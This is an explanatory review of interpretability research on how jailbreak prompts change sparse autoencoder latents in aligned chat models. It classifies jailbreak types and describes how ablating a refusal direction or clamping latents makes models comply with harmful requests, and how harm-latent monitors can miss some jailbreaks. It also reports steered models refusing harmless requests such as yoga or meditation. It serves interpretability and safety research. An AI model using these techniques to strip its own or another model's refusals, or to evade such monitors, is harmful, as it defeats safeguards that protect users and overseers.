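# What Jailbreak Prompts Do to Sparse Autoencoder Latents in Aligned Chat Models

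## Jailbreaks, refusal and sparse dictionaries

A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training also teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model comply anyway. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, compare a model's internal activity on a harmful request with its activity on a jailbroken version of the same request. Some use sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity down into many separate components called latents.

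A jailbreak could act on the model in several ways. Latents that respond to harm might stop activating, as though the request no longer registered as harmful. Latents that respond to role-play, fiction or output format might activate. Or the harm latents might respond as usual without the refusal that normally follows. The difference matters in practice because a detector that monitors the harm latents will miss a jailbreak that suppresses them but catch one that only disables the refusal.

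### Refusal training and why it fails

Developers usually teach refusal in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues write in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that refusal first appeared as a side effect of RLHF. Chat models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous.

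*Jailbroken* (2023) offered two explanations for why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt can pit instruction-following against refusal. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can be capable of answering a request in an unusual form that safety training never covered. Both explanations concern training and data, but they have different implications for the activations. Under mismatched generalisation, one would expect a weak response to harm, whereas under competing objectives that response could be intact.

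### Kinds of jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness, define a jailbreak as a transformation $T$. It takes a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and returns a new one:

$$P_{\text{jailbreak}} = T(P_{\text{harm}})$$

The attack succeeds if the model's answer to the new prompt, $P_{\text{jailbreak}}$, fulfils the intent of the original prompt, $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge therefore compares the answer with $P_{\text{harm}}$ and ignores $P_{\text{jailbreak}}$, whose wording may hide what the attacker wants. Under this definition, every jailbreak forms a matched pair with a plain version of the same harmful request.

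Xu and colleagues sort jailbreak attacks into seven types by the attacker's method, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into seven families by the mechanism that is supposed to defeat the safeguards. For work on latents, a coarser division based on what happens to the words of the request is more useful. Suppose a model had learned to refuse to explain how to make pancakes, and the plain request is "How do I make pancakes?"

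A wrapper attack keeps that question word for word and surrounds it with other text, such as a scene from a play about a cook or instructions to answer as an encyclopedia entry. A rewrite attack asks for the same thing in different words, such as "Which steps turn flour, milk and eggs into a flat breakfast dish?" Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* and note that attackers often use another language model to do the rewriting.

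Persuasion attacks rewrite a request to give the model a reason to comply. For example, someone asking how to make pancakes might claim to be a school cook who needs the method for tomorrow's nutrition class. Giarrusso and colleagues cite a catalogue of forty persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, evidence, emotion and urgency. Five of the six rewrite attacks that Assogba and colleagues tested are persuasion attacks, so their results on rewriting mostly concern persuasion.

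A suffix attack appends text to an unchanged question. In the best-known variety, an optimisation procedure searches for tokens that make a compliant answer more likely, and the resulting string often looks like gibberish. In the pancake example, the prompt would be the plain question followed by a line of meaningless characters.

Attackers combine these methods. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students to attack an Italian chat model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. They had to design their labels to capture combinations of techniques. Attacks that unfold over several turns are also hard to represent as matched pairs, because the full harmful request may never appear in a single message.

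### The residual stream and token positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and the layer updates it in two steps:

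$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one token at a time. An activation is any of these vectors as the model computes it on a particular prompt.

As the subscript $1{:}i$ indicates, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so text placed after a request cannot change the activations on the request itself. A suffix attack can therefore change activations only on tokens after the request, while a wrapper that puts text before the request can also change those on the request.

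It therefore matters where in the prompt a researcher measures activations. The request tokens are the tokens of the harmful request itself. Chat models also process a fixed template around each message, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The assistant-start tokens are the template tokens that the model processes after the user's message and just before its answer. Arditi and colleagues call these post-instruction tokens and look for refusal there.

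Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested how much these few tokens matter by giving three chat models plain harmful instructions with and without the closing part of the template. Without it, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B. The models still refused most of the time, and removing part of the usual template also makes the prompt unfamiliar, so the drop alone does not show that refusal is located in the template. Their other measurements provide further evidence that it is. Activations at the last token of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the last assistant-start token grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

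The last token of the user's message is part of the request in a plain prompt, but part of the attack when the jailbreak uses a suffix or a wrapper with closing text. Two studies that both measure at "the end of the instruction" may therefore be measuring different things.

### The refusal direction

Much of what researchers know about refusal inside chat models concerns a single direction in activation space and not latents at all. Arditi and colleagues introduced it. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran the model on each, and averaged the activations separately for every layer $l$ and every assistant-start position $i$. The difference between the two averages is a vector:

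$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and chose as the refusal direction the one that best controlled refusal while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

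They tested the vector on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along it from every activation made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, while adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The way the direction is built limits its use for telling jailbreaks apart. It is computed as a difference between harmful prompts, nearly all of which the models refuse, and harmless prompts, which they answer, so it can capture recognition of harm as well as preparation of a refusal. Choosing the candidate direction by its effect on refusal favours the refusal component but doesn't guarantee that the two are separated. If a jailbreak lowers a prompt's score along this direction, it may have weakened the model's recognition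 of harm, or it may have left that recognition intact and prevented the refusal.

Later work has found more than one relevant direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. Each such direction still comes from a contrast that the researcher chose in advance, and it yields one number per activation. A fiction frame or a demand for a certain output format would show up only if someone had built a direction for it.

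### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without such a contrast. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a great many activations, and it then rewrites any given activation as a sum of a few of them. Take an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates. The encoder turns it into a code $z$ with $M$ coordinates, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

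$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The approximation is never perfect. What it misses is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. If $d_k$ stands for column $k$ of the decoder matrix, the activation splits up exactly as

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} z_k\, d_k + e$$

Each coordinate $z_k$ is a latent, and $d_k$ is the direction it contributes. Papers often call both "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent" because "feature" also refers to the concepts the model is supposed to represent, which a dictionary may or may not have found.

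The function $\sigma$ sets most of the code to zero. One version, JumpReLU, zeroes every coordinate below a learned threshold, and another, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest. For their JumpReLU dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the latents that are not zero and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. A higher price gives a shorter list of active latents and a worse reconstruction. Their release, for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents.

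The case for sparsity rests on a hypothesis called superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so it assigns them to overlapping directions. This works because few of the concepts are present at any one time, but it makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated things. With more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum, and training for reconstruction alone does not favor one with meaningful coordinates. If few concepts are present at once, a code that uses few directions is more likely to match them.

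Cunningham and colleagues checked this on two small language models. A separate model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. By that measure, the latents were easier to interpret than neurons, random directions or the output of two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. They also edited activations to change the model's answer in a simple grammatical task. They needed fewer changes when editing latents than when editing principal components, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without the sparsity penalty.

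Sparse dictionaries are attractive for studying jailbreaks because different changes can appear in different latents. A harm latent responds to harmful content in the request. A refusal latent pushes the model towards refusing when it activates. A framing latent responds to how the prompt presents the request, for example as fiction, as role-play or in a fixed output format. Assigning any of these labels to a latent requires separate evidence.

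A drop in one SAE harm latent is weaker evidence than it looks that the model has stopped recognising harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes absorption, in which a specialised latent also carries a broader property. A general harm latent could stay at zero on a request about poison because a narrower poison latent already carries the information that the request is harmful. That information can also be in the SAE's reconstruction error, where no latent shows it.

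The error causes trouble in experiments that edit latents as well. If a researcher changes the code from $z$ to $z'$ and feeds the decoder's output back into the model, the edit also throws away $e$, and the effect on the answer mixes the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a form that keeps the error in place:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Many dictionaries are also poorly matched to the models researchers use them on. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on the base versions of Gemma 2, which have had no refusal training, using ordinary pretraining text. The only chat model they trained SAEs on was the 9-billion-parameter one, at three of its 42 layers. Yeo and colleagues applied base-model dictionaries to chat models and report a check that these carry over. This is somewhat reassuring, but a dictionary trained on few refusals may represent refusal coarsely.

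### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the prediction and the second term penalises the total activation of the latents. They inspected 50 random latents from each type of model without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Because a transcoder models a computation, researchers can use it to estimate how strongly one latent promotes or suppresses another. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a warning from the interpretability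 researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict the right output without using the same internal mechanism as the block. Swain and Dutta (2026), who use transcoders throughout *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, put the share of latents that are inactive on any given prompt at roughly 99% for both SAEs and transcoders.

### What counts as a signature

With a dictionary and a set of matched pairs one can say what it would mean for a jailbreak to leave a mark. A signature is a repeatable change in identifiable latents between the plain and the jailbroken version of a request. For one pair and one latent $k$, read at a stated layer and at stated tokens, the change is

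$$\Delta_k = z_k(\text{jailbroken}) - z_k(\text{plain})$$

A repeatable change recurs in the same direction over many requests. A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, and some of them will differ between any two prompts by chance, so Assogba and colleagues test each latent for a consistent shift across their pairs and correct for the number of tests. An identifiable latent is one that another researcher can find again in a named dictionary and whose label has passed some test. A drop along the refusal direction does not meet this definition because it involves no latent, but it can support or weaken a claim about latents.

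The table gives invented activations, in arbitrary units, for one harmful request. No experiment produced these numbers.

| Invented example | Plain request | Recognition of harm weakens | Framing latents switch on | Harm recognised, refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm latent (request tokens) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Refusal latent (assistant-start tokens) | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Framing latent (whole user message) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
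| Model's answer | refuses | complies | complies | complies |

The refusal latent is barely active in every column where the model complies, so its drop shows that the jailbreak worked but gives little evidence of how. The harm latent is needed to distinguish weakened recognition from failed refusal. The harm latent's value of 6.5 in the framing column is arbitrary, because a role-play latent can activate whether or not the harm latent changes. A strong framing latent therefore does not by itself rule out either of the other patterns.

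Real attacks can combine the patterns. A role-play wrapper might activate framing latents and weaken the harm latent on the same prompt. Swain and Dutta propose that a fictional frame activates story latents, which in turn suppress a latent the model needs for refusal. The mixture may also vary between requests under a single attack, in which case an average over many pairs would show a little of each pattern.

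## Telling harm latents from refusal latents

To find out whether a jailbreak weakens a model's recognition of harm or only its refusal, a researcher must first know which latents are involved in each. Plain prompts help little, because harmful requests and refusals mostly occur together.

### Content, position and effect

Researchers can label a latent by content, meaning the text that activates it. A latent that activates on "poison" and "ransom" but not on recipes looks like a harm latent. Most published labels are made this way. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, gives a language model the passages that most activate a latent and publishes the description the model writes.

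Where a latent activates in the prompt can also help label it. Harm latents should activate on the harmful words of the request, and refusal latents on the assistant-start tokens. Yeo and colleagues found that the latents they call refusal latents activate most strongly on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and that activation drops sharply if those tokens are missing. Position is only a hint, though, because attention can also carry information about harm to the template tokens.

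Labelling a latent by its effect means raising or lowering it and observing how the model's response changes. This comes closest to the definition of a refusal latent, but harm latents can have the same effect. If the model refuses because it detects harm, suppressing the harm latent also stops the refusal. Telling the two apart requires evidence that changing the harm latent changes the refusal latent, which in turn changes the answer.

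Tests of a latent's effect also need a control, such as steering with a random latent. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models and steered the models by adding the direction of one selected latent to the activations. On the harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 68.5% of the time without steering, 95% with the selected latent and 2.3% with a random latent. He, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so incoherent output would count as compliance. A rise in refusals is therefore better evidence than a fall, which is easy to produce by accident. The selected latent also raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. This is consistent with a refusal latent, but a latent that made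 the model represent harmless prompts as harmful would have the same effect.

Selecting latents by content often yields different ones than selecting them by effect. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on 861 harmful prompts with the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they set to zero the latents that were active on several tokens of the prompt, at most 10% of the prompts succeeded as jailbreaks on Gemma and 7% on Llama. With latents selected by effect, 33% and 70% succeeded. Most of these latents had Neuronpedia descriptions about programming or punctuation, and only some had descriptions about harm or violence.

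### Finding refusal latents by their effect

Yeo and colleagues worked with the same two chat models, and they also put effect first and looked at descriptions afterwards. Changing every latent in turn would take far too many runs of the model, so they began with a shortlist. They computed a refusal direction $r$ as Arditi and colleagues did. In every layer they then kept the 10 latents whose decoder directions $d_k$ had the highest cosine similarity with it:

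$$\cos(d_k, r) = \frac{d_k \cdot r}{\|d_k\|\,\|r\|}$$

They took the 10 latents closest to $r$ in each layer, rather than the closest overall, to keep latents that are less aligned with $r$ but influence refusal downstream.

To rank the shortlist, they used attribution patching. The idea comes from a slower method, activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on a prompt that it refuses and on a counterpart that it answers, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output moves. Yeo and colleagues measured the output by its first token:

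$$m = P(\text{first token of a compliant answer}) - P(\text{“I”})$$

The token "I" stands in for refusal because refusals so often begin with "I cannot" or "I am sorry". Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from gradients. If $z_k$ is the latent's activation in the refused run and $z_k^{*}$ its activation in the answered run, the estimated effect is

$$\text{IE}_k \approx (z_k^{*} - z_k)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{z^{(n)}}$$

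where the $z^{(n)}$ are $N = 10$ points on the line between the two codes. A latent scores highly if it differs a lot between the runs and if $m$ is sensitive to it.

The two prompts must normally have the same number of tokens. Yeo and colleagues avoided this requirement by running the same harmful prompt twice and removing the refusal direction from the activations the second time, which makes the model comply. They averaged the estimate over all tokens and kept the top 20 latents for a single prompt or a whole dataset.

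Without the shortlist, attribution patching on Gemma often returned latents related to creativity or programming syntax, probably because $m$ depends on a single output token. For the 20 latents found with the shortlist, multiplying the activations by −3 in Gemma or −1 in Llama made the models comply with harmful requests, and setting them to positive values made the models refuse harmless ones. Yeo and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful, rather than phrase matching, which would count an answer that only repeated the word "the" as a successful jailbreak.

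### Sorting latents by harm category

The 20 latents could still include both harm and refusal latents. To separate them, Yeo and colleagues used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories. They kept the seven categories that the models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, economic harm and physical harm, and found the top latents for each category separately. Seven latents appeared in all seven of Gemma's lists, and ten appeared in all seven of Llama's. They called these shared latents refusal latents and the rest harm latents, reasoning that latents a model uses to refuse every kind of request are probably closely tied to refusal itself.

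They then suppressed one group at a time while holding the other at its original values. Suppressing the shared latents produced many more jailbreaks than suppressing the specific latents, even those for the category under test. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents alone had little effect. This result is hard to interpret because the specific latents could appear weak for either of two reasons. They could have nothing to do with refusal, or they could act through the refusal latents, in which case holding those latents fixed would prevent them from affecting refusal.

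A further experiment addressed this. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm latents by −3, which they call clamping, and measured the refusal latents on the assistant-start tokens. If $A$ is the refusal latents' activation before the change and $A'$ their activation after it, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A}$$

As a control, they clamped 100 times as many random latents as harm latents. They also recorded how far the probability of the token "I" fell. The table gives averages over the seven categories.

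| Model | Suppression of refusal latents, harm latents clamped | Suppression, random latents clamped | Fall in probability of "I", harm latents clamped | Fall, random latents clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

So the category-specific latents matter for refusal. The control is more balanced than the factor of 100 suggests, because multiplying an inactive latent by −3 leaves it at zero. If about 99% of latents are inactive on a given prompt, as Swain and Dutta estimate, the random set has about as many active latents as the harm set. In Llama, the random latents produced more than a third as much suppression as the harm latents.

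The control is not fair in direction. Multiplying by −3 does more than switch a latent off: it replaces $z_k$ with $-3z_k$, a value these SAEs never assign, and so subtracts the latent's contribution four times over. For the set $H$ of harm latents, the activation becomes

$$x' = x - 4\sum_{k \in H} z_k\, d_k$$

All the latents came from a shortlist of those closest to the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.19 for the harm latents and 0.23 for the refusal latents. Subtracting the harm latents therefore also subtracts part of the refusal direction, so the activations of later latents that point the same way will fall even if the model computes nothing in between. Random latents have no such alignment, so a better control would be latents that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm. Until someone runs that control, the suppression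 rates of 0.48 and 0.51 are an upper estimate of how much recognizing harm drives refusal in this experiment.

### Is whatever is category-specific about harm?

The sorting rule can fail in both directions. If a model had a latent for "this request is harmful", whatever the kind of harm, that latent would appear in all seven lists and the rule would classify it as a refusal latent. Something like this may have happened with Llama, since Yeo and colleagues list one of its refusal latents with the description "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict".

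In the other direction, the rule calls a latent a harm latent if it is missing from even one category's list. Yeo and colleagues mention latents that several categories share but not all, with descriptions such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". They suggest that the model may move from harm to legality, then to consequences, and then to refusal. If so, some latents are intermediate and belong in neither group. The rule would also label a latent for one style of refusal, such as declining to give legal advice, as a harm latent. And because each list stops at 20, a small difference in one score can change a latent's label, for example when it ranks 19th for six categories and 21st for the seventh.

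The two groups are still useful. The shared latents are more closely tied to refusing than the specific ones, and Yeo and colleagues went on to measure both groups under jailbreaks. But a "harm latent" in their results is a latent near the refusal direction that matters for some kinds of harmful request but not all. Their selection may have missed latents that respond to harm but point away from the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues, who work with single directions rather than latents, found this kind of separation between harmfulness and refusal.

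### Latents upstream of the refusal direction

A more direct way to find harm latents is to ask which early latents feed the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues credit this approach to Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), who studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how strongly the model was preparing to refuse by projecting the activation at the last template token in layer 15 onto the refusal direction. Call this number $R$. Its gradient with respect to an activation $x$ in layer 5 is the change to $x$ that would raise $R$ fastest. The score of a latent is the overlap between that gradient and the latent's decoder direction, summed over the tokens of the prompt:

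$$s_k = \sum_i d_k \cdot \nabla_{x_i} R$$

A latent can score highly without being active on the prompt, because the score only predicts how $R$ would change if the latent became more active.

They tried this on three borderline requests that the model answers. One was for a strategy for hugging a person. The top latents responded to sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the lowest-ranked latents responded to greetings and friendly gestures. Adding one of the top latents on the prompt tokens made the model refuse for reasons that matched the latent. For a question about running a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, adding a latent for infectious disease made the model refuse and warn of a dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction instead made it refuse for different reasons.

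This offers a way to tell the two kinds apart. Raising a harm latent should change what the model objects to, while raising a refusal latent should produce an objection with no particular connection to that latent. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because it can commit to refusing with its first words and make up a justification afterwards. A match between the latent and the stated reason is stronger evidence. However, Lee and colleagues wrote the three prompts by hand to lie near the border, and they expect less interpretable latents for other prompts. The plain requests in jailbreak studies are usually far from that border.

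### Latents that become active when others are removed

All these methods depend on refusal latents being active when the model refuses. Prakash and colleagues found that many are inactive then. Their search also started from the latents closest to the refusal direction. For each prompt, they widened the selection until setting the selected latents to zero made the model comply. They then went through the selection in random blocks of five and kept a block only if zeroing it changed the probability of the token "I" enough.

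This left 110 different latents for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Part of the gap comes from the search, which allowed up to 200 latents per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, where zeroing more led to broken text. Zeroing equal numbers of random active latents produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so it mattered which latents were zeroed.

Of the selected latents, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which the search had chosen them. When Prakash and colleagues left these alone and zeroed only the rest, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Zeroing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, so the inactive latents must have become active once the others were zeroed, and helped to restore the refusal. Researchers call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

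In Llama, 74% of these latents became active on special tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, so the request can affect its activations only through the researcher's choice of what to zero. The latents that became active there therefore cannot be a second detector of harm. They may reflect a disturbance at a token whose activations are already abnormally large, which is why Yeo and colleagues leave it out of their analysis.

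In Gemma, the latents became active on a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of the activity peaked on the opening marker. Raising their activation on that marker made Gemma call meditation harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. The same experiment made Llama produce garbled text containing the word "no". The case for spare refusal latents is therefore stronger in Gemma than in Llama.

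Prakash and colleagues also looked for latents that matter only in combination. An ordinary linear classifier gives each latent its own weight. They used a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of latents:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, z_i z_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of latent $i$, $v_i$ is a short vector learned for it, and the product $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$ represents how latents $i$ and $j$ interact. They fitted the model to activations on the tokens after the instruction, using the harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. They then selected latents whose vectors resembled those of the latents they already had.

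In Llama, zeroing only the newly found latents jailbroke 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off about 12% of the earlier latents that had been active and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%. Zeroing the earlier latents reduced the activation of the new ones by only 32%. The new latents therefore seem to act before the earlier ones in a chain rather than serve as backups, since removing backups should leave the refusal intact. Some of their descriptions mention legal and regulatory matters, but most mention specific topics, such as financial information, that have no obvious link to harm. In Gemma, zeroing the new latents alone jailbroke only eight prompts.

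Jailbreak studies that compile a list of refusal latents from activity on plain harmful requests will miss the inactive ones. If a jailbreak suppresses some refusal latents, others may become active in response, so a model could still comply when activity rises in one refusal latent.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

The weakness of Yeo and colleagues' sorting rule is that all seven of their categories are harmful. A model also declines harmless requests, for example because they are incomplete, need an ability it lacks, or treat it as a person with a body. A latent active before all these refusals is unlikely to be a harm latent.

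Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of prompts from this wider range. Part of their work concerns directions rather than latents. The refusal directions they computed from the 11 sets were clearly different, mostly with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Some led the model to say it had no body, while others led it to say it did not understand the question.

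They then looked at latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at a single template token just before the answer. For each set of prompts, they compared how often latent $k$ was active on prompts that the model rightly refused and on harmless prompts that it answered:

$$\Delta f_k = f_k(\text{refused}) - f_k(\text{answered})$$

For each of the 11 sets, Joad and colleagues took the 1,000 latents with the largest difference. Of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, 878 appeared in all 11 lists at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. They conclude that refusal has a shared core and a long tail of latents that go with particular topics or styles of refusal.

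These numbers probably overstate the size of the core. Ten of the 11 sets use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so a latent that is rare in that pool is more likely to appear in all ten lists. A list of 1,000 is also very long for a single token, since a sparse code has few active latents per token. If fewer than 1,000 latents have a positive difference, latents with a difference of zero will fill the remaining places, and these could well be the same ones each time. For steering, Joad and colleagues used only the top 10 latents from each set. Adding the average of those 10 directions raised Gemma's refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, much more than random latents did. This result is better evidence that some latents have a general role in refusal than the size of the overlap is.

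Combining the two designs would give a stricter rule. A latent that activates before refusals of both harmful and incomplete requests is a good candidate for a refusal latent. One that is shared by all seven harm categories but inactive before refusals of harmless requests is a good candidate for general recognition of harm. Yeo and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish these two kinds of latent.

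### When the dictionary misleads

The methods described so far can find only what the dictionary contains, and that depends on the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two SAEs trained on activations from the same chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and the other with chat data. The web-text SAE could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most refusal-related latent was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself. Either the dictionary lacked the relevant concepts or it spread them over many latents. The chat-data SAE reconstructed the direction better and had better refusal latents for steering. Kissane and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the model is tiny by current standards, but the comparison is clean because only the training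 text differs.

Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries trained on base-model activations, citing another post by Kissane and colleagues that reports such dictionaries usually transfer to chat models. To check this themselves, they trained Gemma's dictionaries further on chat data at five layers. They then replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. The original and retrained dictionaries did about equally well on web text and harmful prompts. On the model's own answers, the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.42–0.48 with the original dictionaries, but only to 0.32–0.34 with the retrained ones.

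For refusal, the most telling figure is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and each dictionary's reconstruction of it, which was 0.98 for the retrained dictionary and 0.86 for the original. These correspond to errors of about 11 and 31 degrees. A base-model dictionary thus captures most of the refusal direction but loses enough of it that a refusal latent could be missing. Yeo and colleagues describe the retrained dictionary's fidelity as only slightly higher, which seems to understate the difference.

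Later dictionaries remove only part of the mismatch. He et al. trained theirs on chat models but used educational web text, so the problem that Kissane et al. found may remain. Joad et al. had chat-model dictionaries for both of the models whose latents they studied, but the Llama dictionary is for Llama 3.1 and the model they name is Llama 3. Even a perfect match would not settle which latents are real. Prakash et al. cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents.

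Written descriptions of latents are another source of error. Prakash and colleagues assigned latents to kinds of harm according to the prompts on which they were active, and asked three people to do the same using the descriptions and the most strongly activating text. The two sets of labels agreed in 13.42% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from the loose activation criterion, which counted any activation above zero on a category's prompts.

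Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents from the 20 prompts that activated each one most, and repeated this with different datasets. GPT-4 described one latent as being about malware and the exposure of private information when the prompts concerned crime, but about transcribing attached media when the prompts asked for things the model cannot do. The researchers take this as a sign that the latent has several meanings. A simpler reading is that it prepares a refusal. They recorded the latents just before the answer, so a refusal latent would be active on whatever the model is about to refuse, and a description based on those prompts would name their topic. If so, a description that changes between datasets suggests a refusal latent, while one that stays with the same kind of harm suggests a harm latent.

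A label can also become inaccurate when the language changes. A forum post, *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, reports a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B whose activation predicts refusal in English and compliance in Japanese. The English result has a p-value of 0.014, which is weak evidence for a latent picked from a dictionary of many thousands, so the reversal may just be a chance correlation in English that didn't repeat in Japanese. Either way, a label checked only on plain English requests needs to be checked again on prompts in other forms, which include nearly all jailbreak prompts.

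## Comparing a request with its jailbroken version

The two prompts in a matched pair ask for the same harmful thing, but the jailbroken one is usually longer, contains other words and often introduces a new topic. Any of these differences can change a latent, even when the jailbreak fails, so a researcher has to rule them out before counting the change as a signature of the jailbreak.

### Prompt length and averaging over tokens

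A latent has a separate activation on every token, so comparing two prompts usually means combining many activations into one number. Suppose a harm latent has an activation of 8.0 on each of the 10 tokens of a request and zero on all other text. If a wrapper adds 90 tokens without changing the activations on the request, the average over the prompt falls from 8.0 to 0.8, which makes it look as if the model recognizes the harm much less.

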